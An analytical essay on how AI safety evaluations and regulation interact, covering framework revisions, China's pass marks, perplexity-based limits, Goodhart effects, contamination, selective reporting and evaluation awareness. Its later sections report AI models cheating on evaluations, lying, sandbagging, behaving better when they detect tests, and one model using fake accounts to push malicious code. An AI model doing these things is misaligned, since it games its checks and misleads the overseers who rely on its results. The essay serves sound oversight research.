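Companies often revise their frameworks, and most revisions alone prove nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the frameworks of five companies, all dated between April and September 2025. Four of the frameworks had version numbers above 1.0.

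Anthropic narrowed its third-level security requirements eight days before releasing the first model they covered. Under the previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, security at that level had to protect model weights against theft by the company's own employees. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic applied third-level protections to Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, because it could not rule out that the model's knowledge of weapons called for them.

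Anthropic kept the same capability threshold but reduced the security required once a model crossed it. The company may have learned that it could not reliably stop such insiders only when it had to meet the standard. Even so, a security standard gives outsiders little assurance if the company that wrote it narrows it a week before first applying it.

The Code makes such revisions easier to catch. A signatory must keep a changelog explaining how and why it changed its framework, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. The Office does not have to approve the change, but it can compare the date with the provider's release schedule and test results.

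### China's pass marks

China has the clearest pass marks. They appear in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services for the public that took effect on November 1, 2025. Its text is in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, and it supports the system through which providers file and register them. It grew out of TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that providers could already use to assess their own services, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*.

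| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automated checking | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

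The 31 risks range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to gender discrimination and disclosing trade secrets. The standard's main text requires the 90% rate. The bank sizes and refusal rates come from an appendix of assessment methods "for reference", so providers probably have more room to use other approaches. Under those methods, a model that misses any one of the expected results for output safety is non-compliant on that part of the assessment.

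A model can give unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and still meet a 90% pass mark. Because of sampling error, a model with a true safe-answer rate of 89% would also pass on about one in six random samples of 1,000 questions. The content of the question bank probably matters more than the pass mark or sampling error. The appendix sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, but two banks of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty.

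Pairing the two refusal tests is a sensible precaution, because a refusal usually contains none of the listed risks and a provider could easily raise its safety rate by making the model refuse more. A model that refused everything would fail the test of questions it should answer. The question bank for that test covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health, on which a cautious developer would be especially tempted to block answers. The standard directs providers to answer all questions that are not obviously extreme or an attempt to draw out illegal content, but the test detects over-refusal only on the kinds of questions in the bank.

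The standard also encourages a form of test preparation. Section 5.1 suggests that providers build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it "to optimize the model", and then retest the model. This is an ordinary way to fix known faults, but the passage does not tell providers to use new questions for the second test, and a model trained on a question may pass without handling similar ones any better. The EU Code, in contrast, lists keeping test data out of training among the ways to show that a result is valid. China's monthly updates to the question banks help only if the new questions are really different.

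Several companies whose models face these tests, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. Companies often help write technical standards, and their engineers know where models fail, but these companies also had an interest in pass marks their models could reach. According to the introduction to the English translation, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it is unclear how far the standard's stricter measures can be enforced when competition is fierce and models change quickly.

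### A limit based on predicting text

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed capability limits for the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026).

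Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. Their version would limit how far AI may surpass human ability and loosen those limits as safety methods improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that the first threshold would prioritize whether people can still monitor a model.

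A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity over N tokens is −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th token in the text. A lower log-perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Researchers also call this figure the loss, and usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text.

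OpenAI calculated its scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. A small change in the score can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do, which makes it hard to choose a limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

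According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki himself said, among other things, that perplexity scores are hard to compare because developers use different test texts and training data, and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's own models illustrate the second problem. As thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

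Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but identified three drawbacks of loss as a limit. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The first drawback is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. IT之家 gives the figures that Kaplan set beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability on which higher is better:

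| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

The second drawback is that a developer can manipulate the measure very easily. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that changes to training can make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. To cheat under a loss limit, a developer would only have to make its model look worse than it is, rather than better, as most benchmarks require.

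Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its automated misalignment scores also fell as pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognizing evaluations, which complicates that comparison.

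The first objection barely weakens Pachocki's full proposal, which already combines perplexity with other measurements. The other two matter most if perplexity determines whether a limit applies. If crossing any one of several thresholds triggered a limit, a developer that inflated its loss would still have to avoid crossing the others.

Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers could still understate both abilities through weak elicitation. Kaplan also calls for outside auditors stationed at the companies and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

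## How can a reported result improve while the risk stays the same?

A developer that worsens its model's loss to stay under a limit changes the reported figure without changing the model's abilities. Most gaps between score and risk are less deliberate. Safety work competes with work on test scores for the same staff and computing, and outsiders mostly see the scores.

### Dividing effort between safety and the score

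The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper on how employers should pay people who do several kinds of work. If an employer can measure only some of the work, a bonus for that part draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, might drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus in such cases.

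Suppose a provider has 10 units of effort to use before a safeguard evaluation. It puts r units into reducing risk and f units into preparing for the test, for instance by training the model to refuse the kinds of request that the test contains. The model's actual safety is r, but its score is r + 2f. The test is known and narrow, so a unit of preparation raises the score twice as much as a unit of risk reduction.

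If the provider spends all 10 units on reducing risk, both the score and safety are 10. Every unit it moves to preparation raises the score by one and lowers safety by one. A provider that cares only about the score therefore ends with a score of 20 and safety of zero, and a reader who sees only the scores would think safety had doubled.

Most providers have their own reasons to care about safety, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Let each unit of safety be worth v to the provider and each point of score be worth p. A unit of risk reduction is then worth v + p and a unit of preparation is worth 2p, so the provider works on safety as long as v is greater than p. In this model, light pressure on the score does no harm, but once p exceeds v, the provider puts all its effort into preparation.

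Real providers would shift more gradually, because the first hours of either kind of work usually achieve more than the last. Pressure can also lead a provider to spend more than 10 units in total, which the example rules out.

Adding a second evaluation helps only if preparation raises its score less than it raises the first. Suppose the regulator adds an evaluation with unfamiliar questions, on which the score is r. If the new score counts half as much as the old one, a unit of risk reduction earns 1.5 points in total and a unit of preparation still earns 2, so the provider changes nothing. If the new score counts twice as much as the old one, risk reduction earns 3 points and becomes the better choice. If the same preparation helped just as much on the second evaluation, adding it would make no difference at any weight.

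The regulator can even use a second measure that preparation also affects somewhat, as long as the regulator knows by how much. If the first score is r + 2f and the second is r + 0.5f, then four times the second minus the first equals 3r, which removes the effect of preparation. Nobody knows such coefficients precisely for a real evaluation. Still, if a model does much better on a familiar test than on an unfamiliar one of similar difficulty, the regulator has reason to ask why.

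### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize these variants.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure reflects both the goal and something else, so picking the highest scorer partly selects for that other factor. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, a provider that picks the highest-scoring of several versions of a model is partly selecting for luck.

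In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Developers often train chatbots to score highly with an automated judge, which was trained on people's ratings of ordinary answers. With enough of this training, a chatbot can produce answers unlike any that people rated, and the judge's scores may be a poor guide to their quality.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automated judge may learn to reward length. A developer that selects for high scores from the judge then gets longer answers that are no better.

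In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure, and in AI that can be the model itself. The same 2022 paper described its models as too weak to do this but said later ones might manage it. Four years later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated at least some of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI counts any step outside the task's rules as cheating and does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that a model that exploits a flaw in a task may appear to have an ability it lacks. On a capability evaluation, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the error leans toward caution.

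The damage also depends on how much a measure can differ from its goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often they differ by an extreme amount. This suggests that one shortcut worth 30 points on an evaluation is a bigger worry than 30 flaws worth one point each, because a provider under pressure needs to find only one shortcut to gain all 30 points.

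### Training on test-like material

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or close variants of them. It can happen by accident because developers collect text from the web, where many benchmarks are published. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites documented cases in GPT-4 and Llama 2.

Esposito and Zhang write a model's score as s = q + ξ + ε/B. Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark, meaning how well its questions separate good models from weaker ones. Contamination adds to the bias and also lowers B, because each question loses discriminating power in proportion to its exposure. A question with an exposure of 0.6 keeps 40% of its power. Running the test again reduces the noise but not the bias.

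On a safeguard evaluation, contamination makes a model look safer than it is, but on a capability evaluation it usually makes the model look more dangerous. A provider that wants to avoid extra duties therefore gains nothing from contamination on a capability evaluation.

A provider can also raise a score by training on material that merely resembles the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They trained versions of a model with a fixed budget and varied the share of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, increased from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited.

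*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects that the experiment tested models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 items judged by an AI model. The experiment therefore does not show that Arena data would help a model win more votes from people. This is a fair point about the leaderboard, but many evaluations in system cards are also fixed sets of questions, often with automated grading, so they probably share ArenaHard's weakness.

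### Choosing the test

A provider that picks its own tests can pick easy ones. For example, any recent model may block a five-year-old collection of attacks, so a score of 99% on it would be little evidence of how well the model handles current attackers. Even a good test doesn't cover everything that matters, so a provider can neglect whatever the test leaves out.

*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, analyzes this last problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that perform well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer knows a different, possibly larger, set and wants the highest published score. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score, then the developer chooses its model, and then the evaluator runs the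 test.

If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for them. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed set that leaves out some relevant tasks cannot guarantee the best result for society. This holds even if the developer never sees the test questions, because it only needs to know the subjects to train for them.

The proposed alternative is to draw a task at random from a private collection. The developer then prepares for every task it believes the evaluator might set, which may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task and TV, the total variation distance, is the gap between what the developer expects in the test and what matters in the world. If the two match, the loss is zero.

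A score from a single task is very noisy, but using more tasks reveals more about the test to the developer. If the evaluator reveals k of N tasks in each round, the upper limit on the loss after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N). With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, this limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. The evaluator can counter this leak by finding and filling gaps in its tests, ideally faster than the developer learns what to expect.

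Truong and colleagues tested the theory with a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. They modeled the questions as mixtures of eight skills and gave the evaluator access only to tasks that used four of them. With fixed public tests, the simulated developer neglected the other four skills no matter how many tasks the evaluator used. With random private tests, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough data came close to the best possible model. The worst arrangement was to publish every task and rarely update the set, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

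The result depends on what developers believe, which is hard to observe. A provider that thinks a regulator knows little about AI would have less reason to prepare broadly, so random tests would achieve less. The simulated developer also cannot fake a score, because it really improves at whatever it trains for. No real provider took part, so the paper explains why narrow preparation is rational but does not measure how common it is. Outsiders also cannot easily audit private tests.

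### Reporting the best of several runs

On a 200-question test with a standard error of 3.5 points, a provider that tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the best result will report a score that is on average about 5.4 points too high. The inflation grows with the number of versions, though ever more slowly:

| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
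| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 6.5 points |

These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. If all the versions answer the same questions, their errors will be partly correlated and the inflation will be smaller.

On a capability evaluation, a provider that wanted to look safe would publish the lowest score, which is too low by the same amount. Selecting a score this way has an especially large effect near a legal cut-off. For a model with a true score of 54% and a cut-off of 52%, doing ten independent runs instead of one raises the chance of at least one score below the cut-off from about 26% to about 95%. An honest provider could instead test one version ten times on separate sets of questions and publish the average, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points.

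Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena made this kind of selection possible by letting providers test private versions of their models without publishing every score. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected random matches from the site from January to March 2025 to find models that providers were testing under false names. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had tested ten.

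The team could not see the scores of those private versions, so it ran its own experiment. It entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. It then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several team members worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models, and they began the study after noticing that users saw one of its models less often than rival ones.

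The paper uses a simulation to estimate how large the advantage could become, but it gives two inconsistent figures. The gain is about 100 points from ten versions in a summary box, and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

LMArena replied that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated that a provider that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that new votes after release would gradually erase the gain. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes. LMArena also noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and that its policy on testing before release had been public since March 2024 and was open to any provider. If a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, however, LMArena planned to mark the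 model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

LMArena is probably right that luck has little effect after thousands of votes. But the overlapping margins do not answer the main complaint, because a provider that may publish either of two copies of the same model will prefer the one with the higher score, even when the difference is within the margin of error. New votes correct the leaderboard over time, but a benchmark figure in a system card does not change after publication.

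Providers had a commercial reason to seek a high rank on Chatbot Arena, because it brought press coverage and customers. No regulator imposed duties based on that rank. The study therefore shows what providers could do with a score they cared about, but not whether they treat results for regulators the same way.

### Testing a different version

The tested version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also differed from the released one. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the Arena was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version as a separate entry, according to the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The customized version's score may have been accurate, but people could not download that version.

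The leaderboard, since renamed Arena, now requires providers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The policy was last updated on April 30, 2026.

The same rule would not work for all safety evaluations. Capability tests often need a version without refusals, and outside testers often receive early versions because the final one does not exist yet. A difference between the tested and released versions is a reason to ask whether that difference would raise or lower the score. A version without refusals will usually look more dangerous than the released product, which is a safer error than looking less dangerous.

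### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation can lower a capability score even when every number the provider reports is true. It can be deliberate, but it can also result from a short testing period before a release or from a team that has not yet learned how to get the best performance from a new model. An outsider cannot tell from the score alone whether weak elicitation was deliberate, whether it was unintended, or whether the model really lacks the ability.

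A tester can never prove that it has found a model's full ability, so no rule can simply demand complete elicitation. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, notes that the EU Code of Practice does require elicitation methods that minimize the risk of "sandbagging", in which the model itself deliberately underperforms.

### When the model notices the test

A result can mislead even if the provider is honest and works hard on its tests. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's tests of unreleased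 models, several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested may or may not change its behavior. The clearest sign that some models do comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which placed models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

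On a wider set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If so, the benchmark result improved mainly because Fable 5.2 was better at spotting the temptations, and a reader relying on the two figures would overestimate its honesty. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so it needs repeating on more tasks.

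OpenAI's researchers found an error in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

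The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it substantially. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

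An improvement in a newer model is therefore hard to interpret. After Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real developer during a British test, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

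Some testers have responded by declining to rely on good results. When Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model talked so often about being evaluated that Apollo did not believe the tests could provide much evidence. *igor ivanov's shortform* quotes the passage from the model's system card. Apollo's decision was sensible, but it left the provider with a clean result that gave little information about the risk.

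Testers mostly detect a model's awareness of a test when the model mentions it, so they can miss it when the model doesn't. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company also thinks a model could hold back on tests of dangerous abilities, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice. That would lower a capability score much as weak elicitation does, but without the provider's knowledge.

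More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even a test built from real conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent. Despite the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, models that did better in their test also tended to do better in real use. A test with such a gap may still help a regulator compare two models, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether either meets a fixed pass mark.

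## Has regulation changed which evaluations providers run?

Leading AI providers tested their models for dangerous capabilities before any law required it, so a test in a recent system card is not evidence alone that regulation works. In 2023, METR proposed that companies adopt frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will test its most capable models and act on the results. A company piloted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

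Comparing providers' tests before and after the laws took effect may not isolate the effect of regulation, because other pressures on testing grew over the same period. Providers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could enforce the EU duties from August 2026.

One reason providers changed their evaluations was that their models improved, which is easiest to see in cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine companies' safety practices, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 96% of single attempts at one set of hacking challenges. Anthropic was looking for new measures because the latest models had mastered nearly all tests of this kind. Google DeepMind added a harder set that simulates whole attacks, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 through 15 simulated networks.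 A provider has to replace a test that its models have mastered whether or not a law exists. Customers who use models to find flaws in their own software also want these results.

Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, says that its criteria for choosing which risks to track draw partly on Meta's framework, and that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

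Companies probably influenced regulators as well. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The EU Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, names four that nearly match: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. When a provider's tests match the Code, that may be partly because the Code's drafters included risks that providers were already testing for.

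A law can also keep providers from dropping practices they already follow, an effect that a before-and-after comparison would not show. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argues that the law formalizes what responsible developers already do, so that they cannot quietly stop later.

Some support for this view comes from promises that the law does not cover. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger thresholds. The same four companies, along with xAI, published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. However, a pause would cost a company far more than a test, so competition alone could explain why companies cut back the pledges first.

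### Separate documents for the law

Regulation has most clearly changed providers' paperwork. Anthropic and OpenAI each now have two frameworks, one for legal compliance and one for their own policy.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also sorts models into tiers by capability and covers how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy in force since 2023. The framework therefore gives little sign that the law led Anthropic to run new tests.

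OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

Keeping a compliance framework separate from a voluntary policy makes sense if legal definitions differ from a company's own, and it also limits the company's legal exposure. California can penalize a developer for breaking its published compliance framework, but probably not for abandoning a more ambitious test that it promised only in a voluntary policy. A regulator who wants to know whether testing has changed should therefore compare both documents with the system cards.

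### Tests for the four named risks

The best recent comparison of companies' tests is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents up to June 3, 2026, and sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, with each expert grading the areas they knew best. They used 37 indicators with no fixed weights.

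For risk assessment, which includes testing, the average grades were C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and D- for xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. These grades depend on the experts' judgment and on what companies choose to disclose, which the institute could not verify. The institute's record of individual tests involves less judgment, and the table summarizes it for six companies, using the model the institute examined for each.

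| Provider and model | Signed the Code's safety chapter? | CBRN weapons | Loss of control | Cyber offense | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Expert red teaming, virology, evading DNA-order checks | Pace of AI research, sabotage, hidden actions | Finding and exploiting software flaws, simulated network attack | Simulated voter-suppression and polarization campaigns |
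| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Virology, laboratory troubleshooting, protein and DNA design | AI research tasks, deception, sabotage | Hacking challenges, simulated networks, well-protected software | None reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Expert-written questions, red teaming | AI research tasks, stealth, situational awareness | Hacking challenges, multi-stage attacks | Study with human participants, simulated conversations |
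| Meta, Muse Spark | No | Laboratory knowledge, scientific agent tasks | AI research tasks, misaligned tendencies, ease of monitoring | Hacking challenges, social engineering | None reported |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Biology and chemistry questions, faulty protocols | Honesty under pressure | Hacking knowledge and challenges | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

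Companies that signed the Code did not all report more tests than Meta, which refused to sign, so the comparison does not clearly show that signing led to more testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed and reported more than Meta because they also tested for manipulation. Mistral signed too, but it reported no tests for any of the four risks, while Meta reported tests for three. Mistral may have given the AI Office results that it did not publish. The Office also had no power to enforce the duties when the institute collected its evidence.

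Meta is also a poor comparison because the AI Act and California's law bind it whether or not it signs the Code. Its April 2025 card for Llama 4 described tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks. By the time of Muse Spark, Meta had added a broad set of tests for loss of control. Regulation could explain the addition, but so could more capable models or a change of leadership. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership reshuffle.

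Chinese companies offer another comparison because China has no binding national rules on these frontier risks. The institute found no tests for the four risks in the documents for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but presented the score as a sign of skill rather than using it to assess risk. The contrast with American companies is consistent with regulation having an effect, but American companies were already well ahead before California's law existed. Chinese companies that offer their most capable models in Europe also have duties under the AI Act.

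Even where every leading provider runs tests, the tests do not follow the Code's categories closely. The first named risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of the tests concern biology and chemistry. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its closely tracked risks to a list for further research. It explained that the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI gives the same reason in its 2026 compliance document and still puts biological tests first. This is a good reason, and it suggests that naming a risk in a code does little when only governments have the information needed to test for it.

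### The case of manipulation

Manipulation is the most revealing of the four risks because OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions within six months.

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated. Its system card for o1 had included a test in which the model tried to persuade another AI model to give it money. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

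Under its updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

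Regulation is very unlikely to have caused this change, because OpenAI dropped the category after the AI Act had become law and drafts of the Code had listed manipulation as a risk. Competition seems to have influenced the update as a whole more than regulation did. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI attached conditions, including that its own safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

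Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) focused on autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. On September 22, 2025, the company added a critical capability level (a threshold for extra precautions) for harmful manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that this addition built on the company's research into how AI manipulates people. They said the new version as a whole drew on evolving best practices and experience with earlier versions, and they did not name any law.

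The timing and wording still suggest some influence from the Code. Google DeepMind made the change about seven weeks after the EU duties began and used the Code's term, "harmful manipulation". Its definition, like the Code's, emphasizes high-stakes settings and repeated interactions. But Google DeepMind researchers had published a study of manipulative techniques in 2024, before anyone had drafted the Code. The Code may have affected when the company made manipulation a formal category, but the company was probably already moving toward one.

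The addition led to new testing. A company representative described a new suite of evaluations in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In the study that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record each participant's attitude on a subject, then randomly assign participants to a group without AI, a group whose chatbot has no explicit instruction to manipulate, or a group whose chatbot does. Afterward they measure attitudes again and check whether the conversation also affected behavior. They separately measure propensity, meaning how often the model uses manipulative techniques.

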